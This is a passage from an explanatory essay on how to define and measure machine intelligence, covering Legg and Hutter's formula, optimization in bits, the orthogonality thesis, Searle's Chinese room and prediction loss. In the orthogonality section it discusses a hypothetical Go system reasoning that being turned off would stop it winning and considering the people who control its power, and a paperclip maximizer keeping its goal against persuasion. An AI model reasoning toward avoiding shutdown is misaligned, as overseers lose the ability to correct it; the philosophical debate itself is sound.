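It also ignores speed. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so a program gets the same score on a slow computer as on one a thousand times faster. But speed matters for most practical purposes. A doctor who needs a week to recognise a heart attack is too slow to help the patient, and Kurzweil had good reason to list time among the resources.

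### Choosing a reference computer

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference computer, in the way that the length of a recipe depends on which dishes the reader already knows how to make. A toy example with only two environments, a guessing game and a maze, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the shortest program for the guessing game is 2 bits long and the shortest for the maze is 5. Their weights are 2⁻² = 1/4 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the guessing game and nothing in the maze, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1. Their scores are

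A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/32 = 0.225

B: 0.5 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/32 = 0.156

Another reference computer might have a built-in command for mazes and none for guessing games, which would swap the two lengths. The agents would behave as before, but B would now win easily.

| | Reward in the guessing game | Reward in the maze | Score when the guessing game is simpler | Score when the maze is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
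| Agent A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.028 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program, so switching computers changes a complexity by no more than the length of that program. Mathematicians usually don't worry about this change, because a few hundred bits hardly matter for a string whose complexity is a million bits. It matters more in Legg and Hutter's formula, where the complexity is an exponent. The swap above changed each complexity by only 3 bits, which altered each weight by a factor of 8. A translation program of 100 bits could alter weights by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

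Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that a different reference computer could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the computer was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any program, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some choice of reference computer. AIXI, the ideal learner behind the original measure, gets the top score by definition on its own reference computer but can score close to the minimum on another.

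Leike and Hutter's proofs use environments with a heaven and a hell. In one example, an agent chooses between two buttons, one leading to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, and the other to hell, where it is 0 forever. A perverse reference computer can describe this environment so briefly that the environment gets 99.9 percent of the total weight. Every agent with a settled first move then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, and its later actions barely affect the score. To favour a particular program, Leike and Hutter used an environment that sends an agent to hell the first time it departs from what that program would do.

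One might try to exclude such computers by requiring that the reference computer and a standard computer can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter reply that someone would still have to choose the standard computer. The rule also might not exclude much. In one of their constructions, the rigged computer makes AIXI follow a given program as long as the program's expected average reward stays above 0.001, yet this computer needs only about ten extra bits to run anything the original could run.

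Sequence prediction doesn't have the same problem, because a predictor sees what comes next whether or not it guessed right, and this evidence gradually corrects a bad starting assumption. An agent that wrongly expects an action to lead to hell never tries it, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

Leike and Hutter call their computers unnatural, and they seem right. For any reference computer a sensible person would pick, a capable general learner would probably still beat a program that does nothing. But nobody has found a definition of a "natural" computer that settles closer comparisons. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid choosing test questions, because the choice reflects the chooser's culture and interests. Their formula instead requires choosing a computer, which has the same effect but is harder to see. It seems better to state openly which tasks matter, as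 Chollet does.

The preference for simple environments is also open to question. On an ordinary computer, a program for the rules of chess would take at least several hundred bits. At 500 bits, chess would have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, so learning to play it perfectly would add practically nothing to a score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for this bias towards agents that do well in simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a guide to which explanations to believe, and it doesn't follow that being good at simple games matters more than being good at medicine.

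### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, suggested another way to put a number on success. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed measuring how small a target an agent hits. This requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and a way to count them. The agent's optimization power is then

log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one it achieved).

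A courier has ten parcels to deliver to ten addresses and wants the shortest route. The courier can visit the addresses in 3,628,800 different orders. If only six other orders are as short as the chosen one or shorter, the choice is among the best seven, or one in every 518,400. The base-two logarithm of 518,400 is about 19, so the choice scores about 19 bits. Finding the single best route would score 21.8 bits, while picking one at random would score about 1.4 bits on average.

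The measure doesn't include hardware, so the courier gets 19 bits for the route whether it came from a supercomputer or from long experience of the city. An idle supercomputer scores nothing because the parcels don't move. Yudkowsky also suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, which would rate the supercomputer as less intelligent than a person who found the same route with a street map.

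The number of bits depends heavily on what the agent might have done instead. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, represents these alternatives with a "default distribution", which describes what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. For the courier, the default might be a random choice among all the possible orders, or among the 28 routes that an experienced dispatcher would consider. If the same seven routes are among those 28, the courier's achievement falls from 19 bits under the first default to 2 under the second. Each figure is correct for its own default, so a comparison between two agents means little unless they share one.

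Bits don't measure how much an outcome is worth, either. The best route might save two minutes in a town where all the addresses are on one street and two hours in a city divided by a river, but the courier gets the same 21.8 bits for finding it. This is because the bits are calculated from a ranking, which gives the order of the routes but not how much better one is than another.

Someone also has to say what the agent prefers. If we said that rain prefers low ground, a river would hit a very small target every day. A reader made a similar comparison in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Computer scientists have solved checkers, so a program can now play it perfectly "as deterministically as water running downhill", and the reader concluded that checkers must require no optimization power. This doesn't follow from the definition, which measures how good the outcome is, not how hard the program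 worked for it. But the comment does point to work that a measure in bits leaves out, most of which was done years before the game, when the solvers' computers searched through the possible positions.

A measure in bits per second would again depend on speed. Richard Kennaway objected in a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) that the rate would rise in proportion to clock speed, but nobody can make a desk calculator intelligent by running it a billion times faster. In *How to measure optimisation power*, another discussion of the proposal, one participant argued that there is no need to count computing resources separately, because their use already affects the outcome. For example, a courier who spends all morning calculating the perfect route will deliver the parcels late. This argument holds only if the ranking of outcomes takes lateness into account.

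### Measuring capacity before naming a goal

Some people think a definition of intelligence shouldn't include goals. An engineer can state an engine's power without knowing where the car will go, and perhaps we can measure a mind's capacity without knowing its goals. Choi's intelligence density, for example, counts the independent outputs that a system can produce per bit of its description, without reference to any goal.

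Choi's measure needs a domain, such as arithmetic or chess. He doesn't see this as a defect, because he thinks intelligence is always relative to some set of inputs and outputs. But a domain functions much like a goal. Choi writes that in practice "intelligence is what gets tasks done correctly", and a task that someone can do correctly or incorrectly has a goal. When he leaves correctness out, a program that only copies its input gets a high score. The engine comparison has the same weakness. Engineers can rate engines without a destination because they have already agreed that an engine's purpose is to turn the wheels.

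A language model that has only been pretrained is a better example for Choi's side. Given some text, it produces a probability for each possible next word-piece. It doesn't try to bring about any outcome, and it will continue a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as an astronomy textbook. But to predict text well, it has to learn a good deal of grammar, chemistry and history, so it would be strange to say that it lacks intelligence just because it has no goals.

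Legg and Hutter can fit such a model into their framework by treating prediction as a game that rewards every correct guess. They criticize tests that contain only games of this kind, including the C-Test, which asks for the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j. The test-taker's answers don't affect what comes next, and Legg and Hutter say that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

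However, turning a model that only observes into a system that acts can take surprisingly little. Suppose someone gives the model a description of a broken pump and the opening words of a good engineer's repair plan. The model continues the plan, and a short program passes each step to a robot. The program supplies the goal, but nearly all the ability comes from the model, which had it before anyone connected the robot.

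This supports Choi on one point, that a system can have a great deal of ability without having any goals of its own. But we can't rank two predictors until we say what makes a prediction good, which is usually accuracy. The goal is then part of the measurement, and the system being measured need not share it. The case against resource definitions requires only that the measurement include a goal.

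### Intelligence and the choice of goals

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals of any kind, we can infer very little about what a machine will try to do from how intelligent it is. Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of final goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible.

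Legg and Hutter's framework comes close to assuming the thesis. Leike and Hutter point out that replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that seeks reward into one that avoids it. The same method of learning and planning then works equally well for the opposite goal.

The thesis is just as true under a resource definition, because a machine's storage and speed don't limit what people use it for. But under that definition, the thesis gives no cause for alarm. A data centre that counts to a billion is no more dangerous if its owners make it a thousand times larger. The argument that more intelligent machines are more dangerous requires a definition under which more intelligence means more success at getting things done.

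Two philosophers, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument for danger as follows:

1. There is a realistic chance of superintelligent AI, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a goal that somebody else has set. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between premises, so they looked for a single meaning that would make both true.

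General intelligence makes the second premise doubtful. People can think about their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that it was a waste of a life. A machine with all our mental abilities and more should be able to rethink its goals too.

Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence makes the first premise doubtful. AlphaGo already plays Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, an improved AlphaGo would need thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and would have to consider the power supply and the people who control it. They ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the game would never think that some things matter more than winning. They see no principled way to allow the first kind of thought but exclude the second.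 They still accept that a powerful system with narrow aims could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would have to compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips. Protecting ecosystems would nearly always lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine would keep its current goal.

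Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe it is. It can also consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and the deaths would not reduce its wins, the machine will correctly answer no.

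Häggström describes one situation in which the paperclip maker would change its goal. An even more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip maker changes its own goal to protecting ecosystems. In return, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker agrees because this will result in the most paperclips. A machine can therefore change even its final goal through purely instrumental reasoning, though not necessarily for reasons we would call moral.

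This reply answers the charge that the argument depends on two meanings. A machine that is good enough at achieving goals in the world would understand power supplies, people and moral philosophy, but it would not need to be moved by moral philosophy. Similarly, a skilled fraudster may understand why honesty matters to the victims and still deceive them.

Müller and Cannon could still be right if some goals are objectively better than others. Häggström thinks this would require that objective moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk without removing it.

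Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for us. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally, such a machine might take our brains apart to build something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion.

Häggström's reply is weakest in assuming that the machine has one clear and stable final goal, as a paperclip maker must if it judges every possible change by the number of paperclips. He admits that his argument is slightly circular, because the two sides disagree partly about whether such goals are possible. People don't seem to have a single final goal, and he attributes our changes of heart to confusion about what we want. A machine that learned its aims from examples might be similarly confused.

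The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. That likelihood depends on which goals developers actually give their machines and whether those goals last.

Häggström also reports the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that we picture a machine's goal as a point that moves whenever the machine examines that goal. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if moral facts compel every intelligent agent. There might also be a moderate number of places where it could settle, some good for people and some terrible, and the designers' job would be to start the machine close enough to a good one.

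## Understanding and correct output

Legg and Hutter's formula scores a system only on the rewards it earns. Two systems that always give the same answers therefore get the same score, even if only one of them understands the questions. The philosopher John Searle argued that no digital computer understands anything merely by running a program, however fast it is and however good its answers are.

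### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, brains, and programs* in response to claims about Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could work out that he didn't, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said the program literally understood the story.

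Searle imagined doing the job of a program that answers questions about a story. He sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the shapes the rules specify. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either.

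Searle later restated the argument in three premises and a conclusion, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They handle symbols by their shape, without regard to meaning.
2. Human minds have contents. Our thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

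Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Critics of the first premise point out that a running computer is a physical machine, and so more than a set of formal rules. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal and form is not enough to make anything crumbly, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle replies that the same program can be carried out by silicon chips, water pipes or a man with a pencil, so any power that only some of these have cannot come from the program. That is fair, since following a cake recipe with sand does not produce a cake. But it leaves open whether understanding depends on the ingredients, as crumbliness does, or is independent of them, like winning at chess.

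The third premise rests on the room, which has been the subject of most of the debate. The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He also found it absurd that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with "bits of paper" could produce something that does. Critics replied in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that this phrase showed he had misunderstood them.

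The phrase does make the system sound much smaller than it would be. Suppose the rulebook were Qwen 3.8 27B, the laptop model from earlier. Printed at 1,000 numbers to a page, its parameters would fill 54,000 volumes of 500 pages each. The man would have to do about 54 billion sums for each word-piece of his answer, which would take him about 17,000 years at one sum every ten seconds, without sleep. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a system would or wouldn't understand.

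Block and the philosopher David Cole argued that a man who memorized all this would be more like two people in one head. If someone asked him in Chinese what he'd had for breakfast, the answer would not describe Searle's breakfast, and the tastes and memories expressed would not be his. So his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that no one in his head understands it. Searle thought this assumed what it was meant to prove, because the only reason to believe in the second person is that the answers are good. Both points seem right. The room doesn't rule out understanding in the system, though good answers alone don't prove it, at least in the sense Searle had in mind.

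Others accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but think that a robot might. With cameras and arms, it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, much as a child does. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man in the room more digits, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link to the world, and that other kinds might work. Searle also pointed out that anyone who appeals to a robot has already conceded that handling symbols is not enough by itself for understanding.

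A third group proposed a program that copies every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined the man operating water pipes and valves laid out like that brain's connections, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood no Chinese, but here he relies on an intuition that pipes can't think. A brain seen close up doesn't look much more capable of thinking than the pipes do.

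### Would more speed help?

Some critics think the room misleads us because it is so slow. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared it to a man who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. His magnet produces waves, but visible light vibrates more than a hundred trillion times as fast as he can move his hand. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same comparison and suggested that Searle had slowed thought down until we no longer recognise it.

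The slow waves are already electromagnetic waves, and speeding them up only makes them visible. If the comparison holds, the slow room already understands Chinese, and speed affects only whether we notice. The comparison therefore doesn't support counting speed as part of intelligence.

Dennett went further and argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that an extremely slow system can still think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

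### Searle against Kurzweil

In 1999 Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had predicted that rising computing power would soon produce machines far more intelligent than people. He thought machines would also need the right formulas, which he expected researchers to finish discovering within a few decades.

For the sake of argument, Searle accepted all of Kurzweil's predictions about what computers would be able to do, but he denied that any of these abilities mattered to consciousness or understanding. He wrote that "increased computer power by itself moves us not one bit closer" to a conscious machine.

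Kurzweil had cited Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov as evidence of machine thought. The computer examined 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that, according to IBM, used about 8,000 factors. Searle replied with a chess version of his Chinese room, in which a man who has never heard of chess follows a rulebook, passes out symbols that happen to stand for moves, and beats everyone. The man doesn't understand chess. Searle thought Deep Blue didn't either, and that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers.

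Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A perfect computer model of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a model of a brain to be conscious. The comparison assumes that understanding is a physical product, like digestion. But a computer that simulates doing a sum has done the sum, and the stomach example doesn't show whether understanding is more like digestion or arithmetic.

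In a published exchange about Searle's review of his book, Kurzweil complained of a "distorted caricature", and Searle answered that Kurzweil had given no evidence of distortion. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), writing to the editor in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, called the Chinese room "hoary" and blamed the dispute on a gulf between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and the newer sciences of mind.

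In a fuller reply in 2002, Kurzweil argued that the man in the room only carries out the program, so what he knows is irrelevant, and that a machine able to speak Chinese must understand it. He added that a brain works by adjusting the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves, so by Searle's reasoning brains could not understand anything either.

This second point refutes the argument that a computer cannot understand because its parts are meaningless. Searle's position is consistent with it, because he thought that meaningless parts could produce understanding if they had the right physical powers, as neurons do. But he admitted that we have very little idea how the brain produces understanding. Without knowing which powers matter, he could show that a program doesn't guarantee them, but not that computers lack them.

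Kurzweil's first point depends on what "understand" means, and Searle had already described a similar ambiguity in the word "intelligent". In one sense, he said, he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog can't have, and in that sense a pocket calculator has no intelligence. In another sense, people can fairly call a calculator more intelligent at arithmetic than they are, because it gets better results. Searle considered this second sense a harmless metaphor. Most people use it when they ask whether machines will overtake us, and Searle was willing to grant that, in this sense, they might.

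### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and Searle's colleague at Berkeley, made an objection that experiments can test. In a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he attacked the assumption that a person's understanding consists of stored facts and explicit rules. Learner drivers may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed. Experienced drivers respond to the sound of the engine, the hill and the traffic, and usually can't state any rule that covers what they do. Dreyfus thought that most human skill is like this and depends on a background of bodily habits and concerns that nobody has written down.

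If he was right, storing more facts could even make matters worse. A program with a million facts about restaurants has to find the few that matter when a waiter drops a tray. If it uses rules to pick them out, it needs further rules to decide when those rules apply, and so on. People rarely notice the problem because the relevant things stand out to them.

Dreyfus was right about the programs he criticized, and Cyc's record supports him. The systems that did master conversation learned it from examples rather than from a list of rules.

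Dreyfus was less successful in predicting what computers would be able to do. He mocked the chess programs of 1965, and two years later one called Mac Hack beat him. He argued that strong players notice promising moves without checking the alternatives one by one, and doubted that programs could play well without that ability. Deep Blue did so by searching through the alternatives. Google DeepMind's later network chooses grandmaster-level moves without looking ahead, which is much closer to the skill Dreyfus described, but it runs on the kind of machine he thought unsuited to that skill.

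Dreyfus's most serious mistake concerned language. In a new 1992 introduction to his book, he wrote that a neural network would require a body and needs like ours to generalize as we do. Language models have neither, yet they can explain a joke or comfort someone after a bad day. He was right that this ability doesn't come from a list of rules, but he underestimated how much of the human background a system could pick up from text.

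### What a finite rulebook must contain

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models fatally undermine the Chinese room argument. It is hard to see how the quality of the models' answers could do that, since Searle assumed perfect answers from the start. But the models make it more natural to ask what the rulebook in his thought experiment would have to contain.

Choi first points out that someone outside the room can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. A book that listed every answer would need infinitely many pages, but Searle's book is finite, so it must contain a general method of multiplying that works for numbers its writers never considered. Choi thinks the same holds for the rest of the conversation, because people can always ask new questions about geography, history or imaginary situations.

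People can only ask questions of finite length, but even the roughly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers are far too many to list in any book.

This is a good reply to anyone who imagines the man looking up ready-made answers in a list, as Block's machine does. It doesn't contradict Searle, who said that the room could use any formal rules, because a method of multiplying is a set of formal rules. To reach the third premise, Choi also identifies meaning with the right choice and order of operations. "The cat sat on the coffee" contains a badly chosen word, and "The mat sat on the cat" has its words in the wrong order. On this view, a system that always gets both choice and order right has everything that meaning requires.

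Choi restricts the claim to subjects that meet three conditions. Somebody must be able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. There must be a sensible way to count different outputs, so that paraphrases don't inflate the total. Correctness must not depend on anything beyond the operations, such as conscious experience. Multiplication easily meets these conditions, but writing a letter of condolence is a harder case because readers differ about what makes one good. Choi would let a panel of readers set the standard, but the result would then hold only relative to that panel.

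The third condition excludes most of what Searle cared about. He never denied that the room gives correct answers, so a definition of meaning based on correct answers cannot refute his claim about the kind of meaning he had in mind. Choi acknowledges much of this. He leaves consciousness aside and describes his account of how thoughts can be about things as "a competing frame rather than a refutation". He also distinguishes knowing a subject, which requires only a fixed method that works, from understanding it, which involves acquiring or changing the method. He leaves understanding for later work.

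Choi makes one point that is awkward for Searle's side. Someone who has seen a dog and someone who has only read about dogs can both write "the dog barked", and the sentence doesn't show which of them wrote it. If understanding makes a detectable difference, people will have to look for it in what a system does across many situations, including unfamiliar ones.

### Explaining, applying and proving

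Teachers often test understanding by asking students to explain an idea and then use it. In people, a good explanation is a fairly reliable sign of understanding, but in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found that it is much less reliable in language models. The models they tested correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94 percent of the time. When asked to write or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, the same models failed about 40 percent of the time. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

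A person who explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it would seem to be joking. For a model, explaining and applying are separate tasks, and the many definitions in textbooks help mainly with the first. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are surely lower now, but the gap between stating a rule and following it remains. GPT-5's errors on long additions are another example.

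Machines' statements about themselves are no better as evidence, because they reflect training or programming whether they claim understanding or deny it. In 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, then agreed, when asked about Searle, that it didn't truly understand meaning. Searle had noted that he could easily program his own computer to print "I am conscious".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do easy things every time. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every group. Their average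 fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

Some of that fall would occur even if mistakes were random, because a system that is right 97 percent of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The questions are also harder for models than randomly chosen easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once.

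Not every error is a failure of understanding. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A short-sighted person may miscount the mugs and still understand what a mug is and how to count. The results still show that these models are less dependable than their scores on harder tests suggest.

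AI systems have had their greatest successes in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. In November, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

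The agents could not have looked up a proof that nobody had written, and they are not plausibly explained by guessing. If a proof has 1,000 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, a random attempt has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing it. Credit for the Navier–Stokes method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But turning even a known method into a complete proof takes a great deal of mathematical skill. If a student had produced either proof, examiners would accept it as sufficient evidence that the student understood the subject.

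Searle could still say that the agents shuffled symbols. The program that checked the Navier–Stokes proof certainly did. It tests each step against fixed rules, and nobody credits it with understanding, so it is a fairly good real-life version of the man in Searle's Chinese room. Finding the proof also required the ability to tell which of the countless permitted steps were worth trying. Anyone who denies that this ability is understanding must be using "understanding" to mean something other than competence.

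The proofs and the easy questions also reward different things. For a proof, one success is enough, because a computer can check the result and researchers can throw the failures away. Someone who relies on a model to read medical scans needs it to be right every time. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the difference is very large:

| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | Success in all 10 attempts |
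|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 74% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99% |

A model can therefore be very good at finding proofs and still miscount coffee mugs. Computing power also has a role that Searle overlooked in his review. When a correct answer is easy to recognise, more computing power helps by allowing more attempts. If 10,000 agents each have a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof, at least one will almost certainly find it. (Real agents share their work, so the actual calculation is more complicated.) Extra power helps much less when nobody can tell the good attempts from the bad ones.

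### Which kind of understanding a forecast needs

"Understanding" in these arguments sometimes means an experience, such as the feeling of suddenly seeing why a proof works, and sometimes a competence, the ability to use an idea reliably and apply it to new cases. In people the two usually occur together, so we seldom have to say which we mean. Searle's argument is mainly about the experience and whatever in the brain produces it, while the tests above measure competence.

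A forecast of superintelligence only has to predict competence. A superintelligent system is one that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains, and people can observe its performance. Philosophers sometimes imagine zombies, creatures that behave exactly as we do but experience nothing. A zombie mathematician would publish the same theorems as a conscious one, and a zombie general would win the same battles, so the general's lack of feeling would not make it less dangerous.

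Some abilities might be impossible without conscious experience. If so, unconscious machines will visibly fail at tasks that require those abilities. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who largely agrees with Searle, doubts that a system could pass Turing's test without drawing on abilities like our senses and movement. This is a prediction about competence, so forecasters can check whether it comes true without first settling what consciousness is.

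Searle's objection is strongest against another of Kurzweil's forecasts, that people would transfer their minds to computers and live on as software. This forecast does require the software to have conscious experience. If the software talked and behaved exactly like the person but experienced nothing, the person would have died, however much computing power was available.

Superintelligence still requires a high standard of competence. Over a long project, small error rates add up, as they did in the 75-digit sums, unless the system detects its mistakes. The system must also be good at work that nobody can check the way a computer checks a proof, such as negotiating a treaty or deciding which research to fund. The results of such decisions may take years to appear, and people may never agree on whether they were right. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence of competence in mathematics,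 but much weaker evidence of competence in that kind of work.

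## Prediction loss as a measure of intelligence

Predicting the next word of a text is much easier to grade than negotiating a treaty, because the correct word is already on the page. Language models get most of their training by making such predictions. Their loss, or log-perplexity, measures how poorly they predict text they have not seen, on average. Unlike storage or FLOP/s, loss measures how well a system performs a task. It still has much of the appeal of a resource measure because it is a single number that falls predictably as developers add computing power and data. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that rival companies use loss to help decide when to hold back.

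### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Suppose a model reads the sentence "Dogs chase cats" one word at a time. Before each word, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The surprise at a word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower probability means a larger surprise.

| Word | Probability the model gave it | Surprise in bits (base-two logarithm) | Surprise in natural logarithms |
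|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| chase | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| cats | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.39 |

The loss is the average in the last column. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually occurred, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, walks through the same procedure with a sentence about chocolate. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

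Suppose that two computers have copies of this model, and one must send the sentence to the other in as few bits as possible. Both compute the same probabilities for the first word. They divide the possible words into two groups with equal total probability, and the sender transmits a 0 or a 1 to show which group contains the right word. They then divide that group in the same way, and repeat this until one word is left. A word with a probability of 1/8 is left after three divisions, so "Dogs" takes 3 bits. "Chase" takes 2 and "cats" takes 1, for a total of 6. Without the model, picking three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would take about 40 bits.

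Real probabilities rarely divide so neatly, but a method called arithmetic coding compresses a message of any length to within about two bits of its total surprise. A model with a lower loss therefore produces a smaller file. Conversely, a compressor that gives some continuations shorter codes than others is in effect predicting that those continuations are more likely.

The receiver also needs a copy of the model, but prediction loss does not include the model's size. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress small pieces of photographs to 43 percent of their original size, compared with 59 percent for the standard image format PNG. But Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up far more space than the compression saved. Choi's intelligence density would count those parameters against the model.

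### From guessing letters to scaling laws

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess a passage of English letter by letter. He estimated from their mistakes that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence. He reasoned that a program with exactly the right probabilities for human conversation could pass Turing's test, because it could identify the replies a person was likely to give. Since 2006 Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, and the size of the decompression program counts towards the total size.

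Mahoney and Hutter come close to saying that intelligence is the ability to predict well. The evidence mostly supports the weaker claim that prediction is a proxy for intelligence. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 language models on 12 benchmarks. The models' average scores rose in nearly a straight line as the number of bits they needed to encode each character of text fell, with a correlation of about 0.95.

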